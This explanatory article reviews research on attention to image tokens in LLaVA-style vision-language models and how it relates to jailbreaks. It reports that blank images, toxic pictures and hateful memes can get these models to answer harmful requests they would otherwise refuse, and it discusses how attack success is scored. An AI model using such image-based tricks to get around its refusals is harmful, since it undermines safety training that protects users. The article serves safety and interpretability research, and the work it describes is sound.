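# Attention to image tokens and jailbreaks in LLaVA-style vision-language models

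## How a LLaVA-style model reads an image and refuses a request

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers usually build one by taking a text-only chat model, which already follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones, and adding a component that converts images into a form the chat model can process. A side effect of this addition is that the model answers some requests when they come with an image, even though it refuses them as plain text. One proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism through which each position in the text draws on the rest of the input, including the image.

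Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, and from its successors LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download them and record every number they compute. Their design is also about as simple as a vision-language model gets, because they turn the image into tokens in the same sequence as the text. A LLaVA-style model is any model that works this way.

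### From picture to image tokens

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector (a list of numbers). LLaVA converts pictures into vectors too. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how LLaVA-1.5 does this. Its image encoder, CLIP, is a network trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP takes the picture at 336 × 336 pixels, cuts it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and computes a vector for each square. Each side holds 336/14 = 24 squares, so the picture yields 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A small two-layer network, the projection, then converts each vector to the length of the language model's token vectors, and the 576 results are the image tokens.

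The number of image tokens depends on the version. LLaVA-1.6 encodes smaller pieces of the picture as well as the whole (*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, 2024). Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report 2,304 tokens for a picture of 672 × 672 pixels in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*. The text therefore has four times as many image tokens to attend to, which complicates comparisons between the two versions.

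The image tokens then join the text. In the order Chen and colleagues describe, the system prompt (general instructions that the developer sets) comes first, followed by the image tokens, the user's request, and the answer as the model produces it. The architecture doesn't require this order, and the original LLaVA's developers randomly put the image before or after the first question during training. In Chen and colleagues' sample of 1,000 image-text pairs, image tokens made up 64% of the input on average.

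### Self-attention, with three tokens

The whole sequence passes through a stack of layers. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 32 layers in Vicuna-7B, the language model inside the smaller LLaVA-1.5. At each layer, the model holds a vector for each position, called the hidden state, and updates it with two modules. The feed-forward module processes each position separately, and only the attention module moves information between positions, as Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Anything an image contributes to an answer must therefore pass through attention, but the size of an attention weight doesn't necessarily measure that contribution.

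Attention works with three vectors per position, which the model computes from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The query of the position whose attention we are following (the reading position) meets the key of every token it may attend to, and each meeting gives a score. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out the calculation in *Attention Is All You Need*. With the mask *M* written in, it is

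$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key vector. Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores from growing too large. For each reading position, the softmax turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights always add up to 1.

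For example, in a sequence of an image token followed by two words, the second word, as the reading position, might have scores of 2 for the image token, 1 for the first word and 0 for itself. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The module's output at that position is 0.67 times the image token's value vector, plus 0.24 times the first word's, plus 0.09 times its own.

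If the image token's score rises from 2 to 3 and the two words' scores stay the same, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Each word loses more than half its weight. Attention weights always sum to 1, so when a LLaVA-style model gives more weight to the image, it gives less to the words.

Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head has its own learned way of making queries, keys and values, and therefore its own set of attention weights. A single answer from LLaVA involves a separate table of these weights for each head in each of 32 layers, so anyone who reports "the attention to the image" has summarized those tables in some way.

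### Attention runs backwards only

The mask *M* is zero where a position may attend and minus infinity where it may not. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is 0, a masked token gets no weight. Models of this kind mask every later position, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

The order of the input therefore determines which tokens can attend to which. If the image comes first, the tokens of the request and the answer can attend to the image tokens, but the image tokens can't attend to the request, so their hidden states are the same whether the user asks for a caption or for something dangerous. If the image comes after the request, the image tokens can attend to the request, which goes through every layer exactly as it would without an image. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) put the image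 before the request in their two LLaVA models and after it in most of the newer models.

A refusal such as "I'm sorry" begins with the first word of the answer, which the model computes from the hidden state at the last input position. LLaVA usually places the image before the request, so this position can attend to the image tokens directly or to the words of the request, which have already taken in information from the image at earlier layers. Each later word of the answer can also attend to the image tokens, so measuring attention at a single position captures only part of the image's influence.

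### What "cross-attention" means here

Several papers call the attention from text to picture "cross-attention", which can mislead. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, cross-attention (which they called encoder-decoder attention) is a layer whose queries come from one network and whose keys and values come from another. Some vision-language models do contain such layers. *Flamingo* (2022) inserts them between the layers of an existing language model, with queries from the text and keys and values from the picture. In *NVLM* (2024), Dai, Lee and colleagues put Llama 3-V in the same family as Flamingo and LLaVA in the other, where image tokens pass through the ordinary self-attention layers "just like the text tokens".

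LLaVA has no cross-attention module, so when *Innocence in the Crossfire* (Nandi, Joshi and Chakraborty, 2025) reports "cross-attention scores" for it, the phrase can only refer to one block of the self-attention weights. The weights of one head form a square grid, with a row for each reading position and a column for each token that it might attend to. The rows of this block are text positions and its columns are image tokens, so "text-to-image attention" is a safer name for it. For a 40-token request and a LLaVA-1.5 image, the block contains 40 × 576 = 23,040 weights in every head of every layer.

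In a Flamingo cross-attention layer, the softmax runs over image features alone, so their weights add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and they can't take weight from text. The idea that a harmful picture pulls attention away from the words only makes sense in a model where image and text share a softmax.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and how to count them

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. The original LLaVA's developers first trained the projection alone on 595,000 captioned pictures, then trained the projection and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about pictures. None of these types of example is meant to teach refusal, so LLaVA's tendency to refuse seems to come mainly from the underlying language model.

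A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. Even a blank image can work. In *VLM-GUARD*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show LLaVA refusing a question about how to rob a bank, then answering the same question when a blank image accompanies it. Across 100 harmful requests, adding the blank image raised the attack success rate from 15% to 34%.

That rate is the share of unsafe requests that a study's test counts as answered harmfully, so it depends on the test used. One method searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. The other takes more compute and uses a judge, a second language model that labels the answer safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, a model built for this kind of classification, is a common judge.

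Both methods make mistakes, and phrase matching makes some obvious ones. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) told three models to answer each question and then apologise. Attack success on one benchmark, as measured by phrase matching, fell to almost zero even though the models had been told to answer. They also noticed that one language model often refused without using any of the standard phrases, and phrase matching would count those refusals as successful attacks.

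The same paper compared phrase matching with Llama Guard directly, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. If two scorers each call 80% of answers harmful, and do so independently, they will still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. Agreement of 68% then earns a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement earns 1. Guo and colleagues found values that were mostly negative or close to 0. The two methods agreed about as often as chance would have it.

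This is a serious problem for comparing attack success rates across papers. It matters less within one paper, where the same test scores every kind of image, provided the images don't also change how the model words its refusals. Judge models can still be useful. In the blank-image study, Zhang and colleagues had two judge models sort 85,927 responses into refusals and answers, and the two agreed on 95.3%. Judging whether a model refused is easier than judging whether its answer was harmful, which may explain some of the gap.

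Nandi and colleagues combine the two methods. They count an attack as successful only if the answer contains none of 13 refusal phrases and Llama Guard classifies it as unsafe. Requiring both helps avoid counting nonsense as success. But one of the phrases is "It is important", which could easily appear in the middle of a fully compliant answer. A match anywhere in the text rules out a success, so their success rates are probably too low.

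### The pictures, and the hypothesis

Nandi and colleagues used pictures of animals, birds and flowers as harmless images. Their toxic images, whose visible content is itself harmful, show bloodshed, domestic violence, illegal drugs, firearms and pornography. Their memes, which are pictures with text laid over them, come from a Facebook collection of hateful memes and target women, Muslims, African Americans, disabled people and LGBTQ people. The harm in a meme often comes from the combination of picture and text, and neither has to be offensive alone. In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from real memes, with 50,430 pairings of a meme and an instruction, some harmful and some benign.

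Rendered-text images (many papers call them "typographic") are pictures of written words, and they move harmful text from the request into the picture. A blank image, which is a plain canvas, serves as the control because its effects can't come from harmful content. Zhang and colleagues also attached everyday photographs to check whether an ordinary picture has the same effect as a blank one.

These types of image differ in more than how harmful they are. Memes contain writing and scenes of violence contain people, while a picture of a flower or a bird may contain neither. If a model attends more to toxic images than to harmless ones, the harm is only one possible explanation.

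The hypothesis, which combines claims from two papers, is that harmful images draw attention to the image tokens and that this shift makes the model comply. Guo and colleagues used harmless instructions and measured more attention to harmful pictures than to safe ones. They concluded that this raises the risk of unsafe output. Nandi and colleagues measured attention under unsafe requests and took the result as support for their view that memes can be as effective as toxic images in a jailbreak.

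The second half is a causal claim that could be true in at least two ways. Attention weight that goes to the picture is taken from other tokens, perhaps the words that mark a request as dangerous. In that case, any picture that draws enough weight should make the model less likely to refuse, even a photograph of a flower. Or the extra attention might carry more of the harmful picture's content into the answer, which is closer to how Guo and colleagues put it and would mean that the flower should have no effect.

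## How attention to image tokens is measured, and what ordinary prompts show

To test whether a harmful picture draws attention, a researcher has to reduce LLaVA's tables of attention weights to one number and know its typical value for ordinary prompts. Most of the evidence on ordinary prompts comes from research on making these models faster or stopping them from describing objects that aren't in the picture. None of this evidence concerns safety, but it provides the baseline for measuring any shift that a harmful picture might cause.

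### From a table of weights to one number

The calculation starts with one reading position's row in one head's table. The attention share is the sum of that row's entries for image tokens. For reading position *t*, layer *ℓ* and head *h*, it is

$$s_t^{\ell,h}=\sum_{j\in I}A_{tj}^{\ell,h}$$

where *I* is the set of image tokens and *A* is the table of weights. Every head has its own share at every layer and reading position, so the next step is to average. Over a set *T* of reading positions and *H* heads, the share at layer *ℓ* is

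$$S^{\ell}=\frac{1}{|T|\,H}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}s_t^{\ell,h}$$

and the attention per token is that share divided by the number of image tokens:

$$e^{\ell}=\frac{S^{\ell}}{|I|}$$

Researchers then average over prompts, and some of them also average over layers.

Chen and colleagues defined these two measures in March 2024 and named them attention allocation and attention efficiency. They were developing FastV, which speeds up a model by deleting image tokens partway through it. Their formulas sum the weights over all the tokens of an answer without dividing by the number of tokens, so a 200-token answer would count ten times as much as a 20-token one. They must have divided at some point, since they report their results as percentages of a total, but anyone who repeats the measurement has to decide how to do this.

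The image tokens' share of attention measures how much weight the image as a whole diverts from the text. Attention per token measures how much a typical patch gets, which is more useful for choosing patches to delete. The jailbreak hypothesis concerns the share, because under a softmax the text gets less attention only if the image tokens together get more.

### Positions, heads and layers

Researchers differ on which generated tokens to measure attention from. Chen and colleagues used every token of the answer. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *MINT*, left out the first generated token because it has no earlier output to attend to. That is reasonable for studying image descriptions, but in a study of refusals it would omit the step at which "I'm sorry" usually begins.

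The choice matters because attention to the picture changes as the answer grows. In *RAVE*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked it token by token in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image's share of attention was noticeable at first, then steadily declined, while attention to the answer so far increased. They plot only one mathematics problem and one text-reading task, but they cite several other groups who found the same decline. For the same model and picture, image attention averaged over a long answer should therefore be lower than image attention measured at its start.

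Averaging attention over the whole answer could mislead a study of jailbreaks, because compliant answers tend to be longer than refusals. If the share of attention on image tokens falls as an answer gets longer, compliant answers will have a lower average share, regardless of how much attention the image received when the model began to comply. Measuring attention at a fixed position avoids this problem.

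Averaging over heads can also hide whether a model has a head that attends almost entirely to the image. If one head out of 32 puts 96% of its weight on image tokens and the other 31 put none there, the average share is 3%, the same as if every head put 3% there.

Averaging over layers can also hide changes in attention. Suppose the image share is 0.50 in the first two of 32 layers and 0.03 in the other 30. The average over layers is (2 × 0.50 + 30 × 0.03)/32, or about 0.06. If the share falls to 0.05 in the first two layers and doubles to 0.06 in the other 30, the average is (2 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.06)/32, which is exactly the same. A study that reports only this average would find no difference between the two cases.

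### What ordinary prompts show

Chen and colleagues drew their 1,000 image-text pairs from four collections, covering captions, questions about pictures, college-level problems, and decisions for robots and vehicles. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs and recorded the attention from each generated token, treating the first two layers as shallow and the remaining 30 as deep.

Image tokens made up 64% of the input, but the system prompt received 85% of the attention in the deep layers and 472 times as much per token as the image. Image tokens also received the least attention per token in the shallow layers, but there they received about half as much as system-prompt tokens.

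The per-token ratio of 472 is large partly because the image's share of attention is divided among many tokens. If a system prompt of 35 tokens gets 0.85 of the attention, each of its tokens gets 0.85/35 ≈ 0.024. An image token gets 1/472 of that, so 576 image tokens together get about 0.03. The model therefore still gives the image about 3% of its attention, and a few heads might account for most of that.

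Later work on LLaVA found the same drop. In *LLaVA-Mini*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) plotted attention layer by layer in four models: LLaVA-1.5 at 7B and 13B, and two 7B versions of LLaVA-1.6 built on different language models. Attention to the image started high and fell sharply, and in the deeper layers over 80% of attention went to what they call instruction tokens. They also measured how evenly attention was spread over the image, and found that early layers attended to almost all the patches while later layers focused on some of them.

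*LLaVA-Mini* suggests that the instruction tokens absorb the visual information they need in the early layers, and that the model then works from those tokens. The 80% figure is weak support for this because it counts the system prompt as part of the instruction. In LLaVA-1.5, the system prompt comes before the image, so it can't absorb anything from it. If Chen and colleagues' 85% is right, most of the attention counted in the 80% goes to tokens that contain no visual information. The user's request may still work the way *LLaVA-Mini* describes, but with a much smaller share of the attention. Deleting image tokens at different depths provides better evidence for this.

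*MINT* measures attention to the system prompt and the question separately. Wang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about 500 photographs and stopped each answer at 20 tokens. In the first layer, most of the attention went to the image, and in the second, most went to the question. From the third layer on, the system prompt received the most attention.

The three studies agree closely about the deep layers but less about the first two layers, where Chen and colleagues found that generated tokens attended mainly to earlier generated tokens. The results may be compatible, because the short answers in *MINT* left little earlier output to attend to, and Chen and colleagues averaged the two layers together. All three studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B, though, and only *LLaVA-Mini* also examined LLaVA-1.6.

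In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison to the first answer token. Using science questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, they found that scores on text tokens were about 2.5 times those on image tokens, averaged over 35 layers. The large number of image tokens could have diluted their average, so the researchers also summed the scores, and the total for text was still higher. LLaVA-1.6-7B had the same bias toward text.

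However, these scores are from before the softmax, so their ratio doesn't determine the ratio of attention weights. Scores of 5 and 2 differ by a factor of 2.5, as do scores of 0.5 and 0.2, but after the softmax the first pair gives weights in a ratio of about 20 to 1 and the second about 1.3 to 1. Adding 10 to every score would change the factor of 2.5 without changing any weight. Totals of raw scores have the same problem. *Look on Demand* supports the claim that text tokens get higher scores than image tokens, but its factor of 2.5 can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' 472.

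The steep drop in attention to image tokens was found in LLaVA and similar models answering questions about pictures, and it does not occur in every model or task. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) examined VILA-U, a model that both interprets and generates pictures. Its attention to image tokens dropped sharply in the deeper layers when it was interpreting a picture, but stayed high in all layers when it was generating one. *SkyNative* (2026) describes a model for remote-sensing images that keeps a relatively high share of its attention on image tokens through most of its middle and deep layers, unlike the models with a conventional image encoder that it was compared with.

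### Attention sinks

The system prompt gets so much attention because it contains attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. An attention head must distribute all of its weight even when no token has useful information, and in language models that weight often goes to the beginning-of-sequence token or to punctuation.

A model can depend on a text sink even when the sink's content is unimportant. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of the system prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on one captioning benchmark fell from 100.3 to 17.5, and on two other benchmarks the model no longer gave valid answers. By comparison, deleting half of the image tokens after the second layer barely reduced performance.

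Some image tokens are sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that the same patches got high weights from every word, whether it was "knife" or "cup". Most of these patches were in the background.

Attention alone can't separate such a patch from one that is relevant to the question, so Kang and colleagues looked at the hidden states. In the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, text sinks have enormous values in two particular entries of the hidden state, numbers 1415 and 2533. The image sinks have them in the same two entries. For a hidden state *x* with *D* entries, the test is

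$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}}\;\geq\;20$$

The denominator is the typical size of an entry, so a token counts as a sink if either of the two entries is at least 20 times that size.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the text from attending to the image sinks, and LLaVA's performance barely changed, but it fell significantly when they instead blocked attention to an equal number of randomly chosen image tokens. The sinks had high attention weights, but each weight multiplies a token's value vector, and a large weight on a very small vector adds very little. Kang and colleagues also measured how much each token added to the text positions and found that the sinks added much less than other image tokens.

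A head's image share includes attention to sink patches and attention to the rest of the picture. To separate them, Kang and colleagues propose the visual non-sink ratio, the fraction of a head's image attention that goes to non-sink patches. A head with an image share of 0.40 and a ratio of 0.25 gives 0.10 of its attention to non-sink patches. Heads with high ratios tended to focus on the objects that the text was about, while heads with low ratios had scattered attention patterns.

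Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, traced some of LLaVA-7B's image sinks to the image encoder, which typically produces three to five vectors with unusually large norms per picture. These remain sinks inside the language model, but their large values are in different entries from the ones Kang and colleagues used. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, sinks from the image encoder got an average attention weight of 1.13%, sinks that arose in the language model got 1.27%, and all other image tokens got 0.15%.

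Those seem to be percentages of the attention within the image. If they were percentages of all attention, about 570 ordinary image tokens at 0.15% each would account for about 87% of the total, which would contradict the deep-layer results above. Such numbers are easy to misread when papers use "attention" for both measures.

Luo and colleagues argue that the inherited sinks are useful because they summarise the whole picture. A model given only these tokens did well on questions about the general scene, and leaving them out helped with questions about details. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, disagree. They found that the encoder's sinks were almost identical across 1,000 different images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and that the language model largely ignored them. Deleting both kinds of sink changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average benchmark score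 only from 52.7 to 52.8.

The deletion result shows that LLaVA can do without these tokens on standard benchmarks, but the tokens might still carry information that other patches duplicate. The similarity result is also inconclusive. Cosine similarity depends mostly on a vector's largest entries, so two sinks that share a few huge values could score 0.99 and still differ in their other entries. More important for jailbreak research, Fan and colleagues also report that when they deleted the sinks that arise in the language model, the attention moved to the text sinks in the system prompt.

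Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found the same movement in newer models and explained it. They studied ten models from four families, none of them LLaVA. A text sink has a key that scores highly with almost any query, and an image token becomes a sink if its key points in the same direction. When they gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention that went to image tokens. With a random key of the same length, they received at most 9%.

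Seven of the ten models had strong image sinks. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention inside the picture. The language model seems to matter more than the image encoder, because two models with the same encoder but different language models had sink shares of 2% and 24%.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues then edited the keys to remove the sinks. In four of the seven models, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. So 10 to 20 percentage points of attention can shift between the image and the text with little effect on accuracy. If a toxic image raised the image share by that amount, the extra attention might simply have shifted from the system prompt to a few background patches.

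The three Gemma-4 models were the exceptions. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question tokens can't attend to the text sink there, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output, so sinks can't be removed without effect in every architecture.

*Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) reports experiments in the opposite direction, with edits that take attention away from the sink in four models, including LLaVA-OneVision, a later member of the LLaVA family. The picture gained more of this attention than the question and answer options did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the sink lost 5.9 percentage points and the picture gained 2.7. But the size of the shift didn't track the improvement in accuracy. The image's share of attention rose more in Gemma than in a smaller Qwen model, yet Gemma's accuracy improved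 less. Attention could also move between words while the total for the text changed little. In one example, it rose on "perpendicular" and fell on "bed".

Sinks also depend on depth. In *SAGE*, Song and Yoo (2026) asked a model different questions about the same picture and compared the patches that got the most attention at each layer. In the early and final layers, these patches were nearly the same whatever the question. In the middle layers, attention moved to a menu board when the user asked for the price of an espresso and to a clock when the user asked for the time. Song and Yoo found this pattern in both LLaVA-1.5 and newer models.

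LLaVA's middle layers give image tokens only a small share of their attention, but which image tokens receive it depends on the user's question. A study that averages over all layers mixes this question-dependent attention with the fixed patterns in the early and late layers, and a study that reports only the share of attention going to the image can't detect it.

### More tokens, less attention each

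Attention per token also depends on how many tokens the image is divided into. If the image's total share of attention is 0.20, the average for LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens is 0.20/576 ≈ 0.00035 per token. With 2,304 image tokens and the same total share, the average is 0.20/2,304 ≈ 0.00009. This is a quarter of the first figure, even though the share of attention left for the text is the same in both cases.

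The image share also depends on the number of image tokens, even when the attention scores stay the same. At a share of 0.20, the exponentials of the image scores add up to a quarter of the total for the text scores. If the number of image tokens rises from 576 to 2,304 and every token keeps the same score, the two totals become equal. The image share then rises to 0.50, while attention per image token falls to 0.00022.

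Real models may not follow either pattern, because the scores may change as well. *SkyNative* sensibly compares how attention changes from layer to layer and gives little weight to absolute shares across models with different numbers of tokens.

This is harder with LLaVA-1.6, also called LLaVA-NeXT, because its token count depends on the shape of the image. Hugging Face's *LLaVA-NeXT* documentation page gives three shapes, with maximum sizes of 672 × 672, 336 × 1344 and 1344 × 336 pixels. The *llava next* documentation page for MindNLP, another software library, lists five default sizes, none with a side longer than 1,008 pixels. The available shapes therefore seem to depend on the configuration.

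Each 336 × 336 piece yields 576 tokens, and a reduced copy of the whole picture yields another 576. The table gives the resulting token counts for the listed sizes and shows what an image share of 0.20 would mean for each.

| Size in pixels | Pieces | Image tokens, with the whole-picture copy | Attention per token at a share of 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 336 × 336 (LLaVA-1.5) | 1, no extra copy | 576 | 0.00035 |
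| 336 × 672 or 672 × 336 | 2 | 1,728 | 0.00012 |
| 336 × 1008 or 1008 × 336 | 3 | 2,304 | 0.00009 |
| 672 × 672 | 4 | 2,880 | 0.00007 |
| 336 × 1344 or 1344 × 336 | 4 | 2,880 | 0.00007 |

Chen and colleagues' figure of 2,304 tokens for a 672 × 672 picture matches the token count for the four pieces without the copy of the whole picture. With the copy, LLaVA-1.6 has five times as many image tokens as LLaVA-1.5 for a picture of this size. The exact number also depends on details such as whether the software trims the padding around a picture that doesn't fill its grid, so it's safer to count the tokens the model receives than to calculate the number from the picture's size.

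Under this rule, a wide picture and a square one can differ by 1,152 image tokens in the same model. If the memes in a study are mostly one shape and the harmless photographs another, LLaVA-1.6's attention to them could differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Cropping every picture to the same shape would remove this problem.

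## When an attention pattern counts as an explanation

Even an exact measurement of the image's share of attention may not show why the model answered. Suppose the share is higher when LLaVA complies with a dangerous request than when it refuses. The extra attention may have caused the compliance, or something else about the image may have caused both. Language model researchers have debated what attention weights can explain since 2019, and most of their arguments also apply to attention on images.

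Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, like a heatmap that highlights the gun in a photograph. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the output. The jailbreak hypothesis is useful only if it is faithful, because a developer couldn't use a merely plausible account of attention to work out what to fix.

### Two papers with opposite titles

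In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions that faithful attention weights should meet. Words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested small networks, most of which sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, computed a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer made the prediction from that average.

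For the first condition, Jain and Wallace measured how much the prediction changed when they removed a word, and how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in that word. They ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by attention, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between attention and sensitivity averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

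Replacing the LSTM with a component that processes each word separately raised tau to about 0.65 on both. The LSTM seems to be the main reason tau was lower, since it mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state before the attention layer. A high weight on the hidden state at the word "waste" is therefore not necessarily a high weight on the word itself. LLaVA has the same problem. By the middle layers, the hidden state at a word of the request may contain information from the picture, yet attention to that word counts as attention to text.

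To check the second condition, Jain and Wallace froze the hidden states and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the network had put a lot of weight on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the network still gave the review the same strongly negative score. Random shuffles of that review's weights changed its score by a median of 0.006. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When a patient has the disease, a few words in the record determine the prediction, and changing the weights in those cases did change it.

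Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first set of results convincing and objected to the second. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text. The average film review has 179 tokens, so their search could adjust 179 numbers to keep one number fixed, and its success is unsurprising. The existence of other weights that give the same output also doesn't show that the network's own weights did nothing. If someone gets 8 by adding 3 and 5, those numbers produced the result even though 2 + 6 also makes 8.

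Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own:

- They trained networks whose attention was fixed at equal weights for all words. On news topics the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it, so they dropped the two news datasets.
- They trained the same network eight more times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights looked less remarkable.
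- They gave the original network's weights to a simpler one that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this second network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the borrowed ones. The weights therefore carried information about which words matter.
- They trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, with almost no loss of accuracy, though the attention patterns differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. As a guide for the simpler network, the copies' weights were usually poor. On film reviews they gave a score of 0.700, against 0.863 for equal weights.

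The fourth test shows that networks can reach nearly the same predictions with quite different attention, so the weights alone can't establish the one faithful account of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this should give researchers pause. Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations also stands. But the fact that other weights would have given the same answer doesn't show that the actual weights played no part. Anyone who alters a model's attention has to ask whether the model could ever produce the altered pattern, and how much its attention varies to begin with.

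Both papers tested networks with one attention layer directly before the prediction, whereas the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. If the attention weights in one layer are changed, later layers can compensate. The percentages from 2019 therefore don't transfer to LLaVA, although the papers' objections still apply.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

There is also a simpler reason for caution, which LLaVA's image sinks have already illustrated: a large weight on a short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position *i* as

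$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where *α* is the attention weight and *f*(*x*) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They measure a token's contribution by the length of the whole product, ‖*αf*(*x*)‖. This is norm-weighted attention ("norm" means length).

Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 5. Their contributions are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the second token contributes more than five times as much with a ninth of the weight. If the first were an image token and the second a word, the image share would be 90% by attention weight but 0.09/0.59, or about 15%, by norm-weighted attention.

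Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT, an early language model, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's vectors were short where its weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths usually stayed within about 22% of a head's average, so for most tokens the weight is a tolerable guide to the contribution. The weights are misleading mainly for attention sinks, which receive most of the attention in LLaVA's deeper layers.

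Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) applied the method to vision-language models in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*. For the last text token, norm-weighted attention increased through the middle and later layers, then dropped suddenly in the last few. The pattern was almost identical across 50 randomly chosen images. The first five tokens of the sequence still received far more attention than the rest, so weighting by norm did not remove the concentration on a few tokens in this case.

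Norm-weighted attention also has limits, because it measures the length of each contribution but not its direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that makes no difference to the next word. Attention brings information from the image to the text, but later computation, mostly in other modules, turns it into an answer. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, tracked how far the correct answer led its competitors at each layer of LLaVA-1.5. At layer 24, where they located the peak of visual integration, the feed-forward modules accounted for 82% of the change in that lead and attention for the rest.

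### The same argument about pictures

In the position paper *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) urges researchers to stop explaining each type of input separately. He imagines a medical system that receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes, ignores the X-ray, and diagnoses pneumonia from a phrase in the notes. One heatmap highlights the lungs and another highlights words in the notes, which wrongly suggests that the system used both. In his view, attention reflects alignment between inputs, not causal influence.

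He cites both 2019 papers as evidence that attention weights can change without changing predictions. This accurately reports what Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded but leaves out the rest of their reply. His more useful point is that separate heatmaps don't measure how much each input contributed. He proposes removing one input, or replacing it with a neutral stand-in, and measuring how the explanation for the other input changes. A neutral stand-in is hard to find for refusals, because even a blank image, the obvious candidate, more than doubled the success rate of attacks on LLaVA in Liu, Wang and colleagues' experiment.

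More direct evidence comes from research on hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't in the picture. A common theory is that the model hallucinates because it pays too little attention to the image. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *When Looking Is Not Enough*. If it is right, the image's share of attention should be low at the layer where the model commits to a hallucinated word. They measured this share from the position that produces the next word and averaged it over attention heads.

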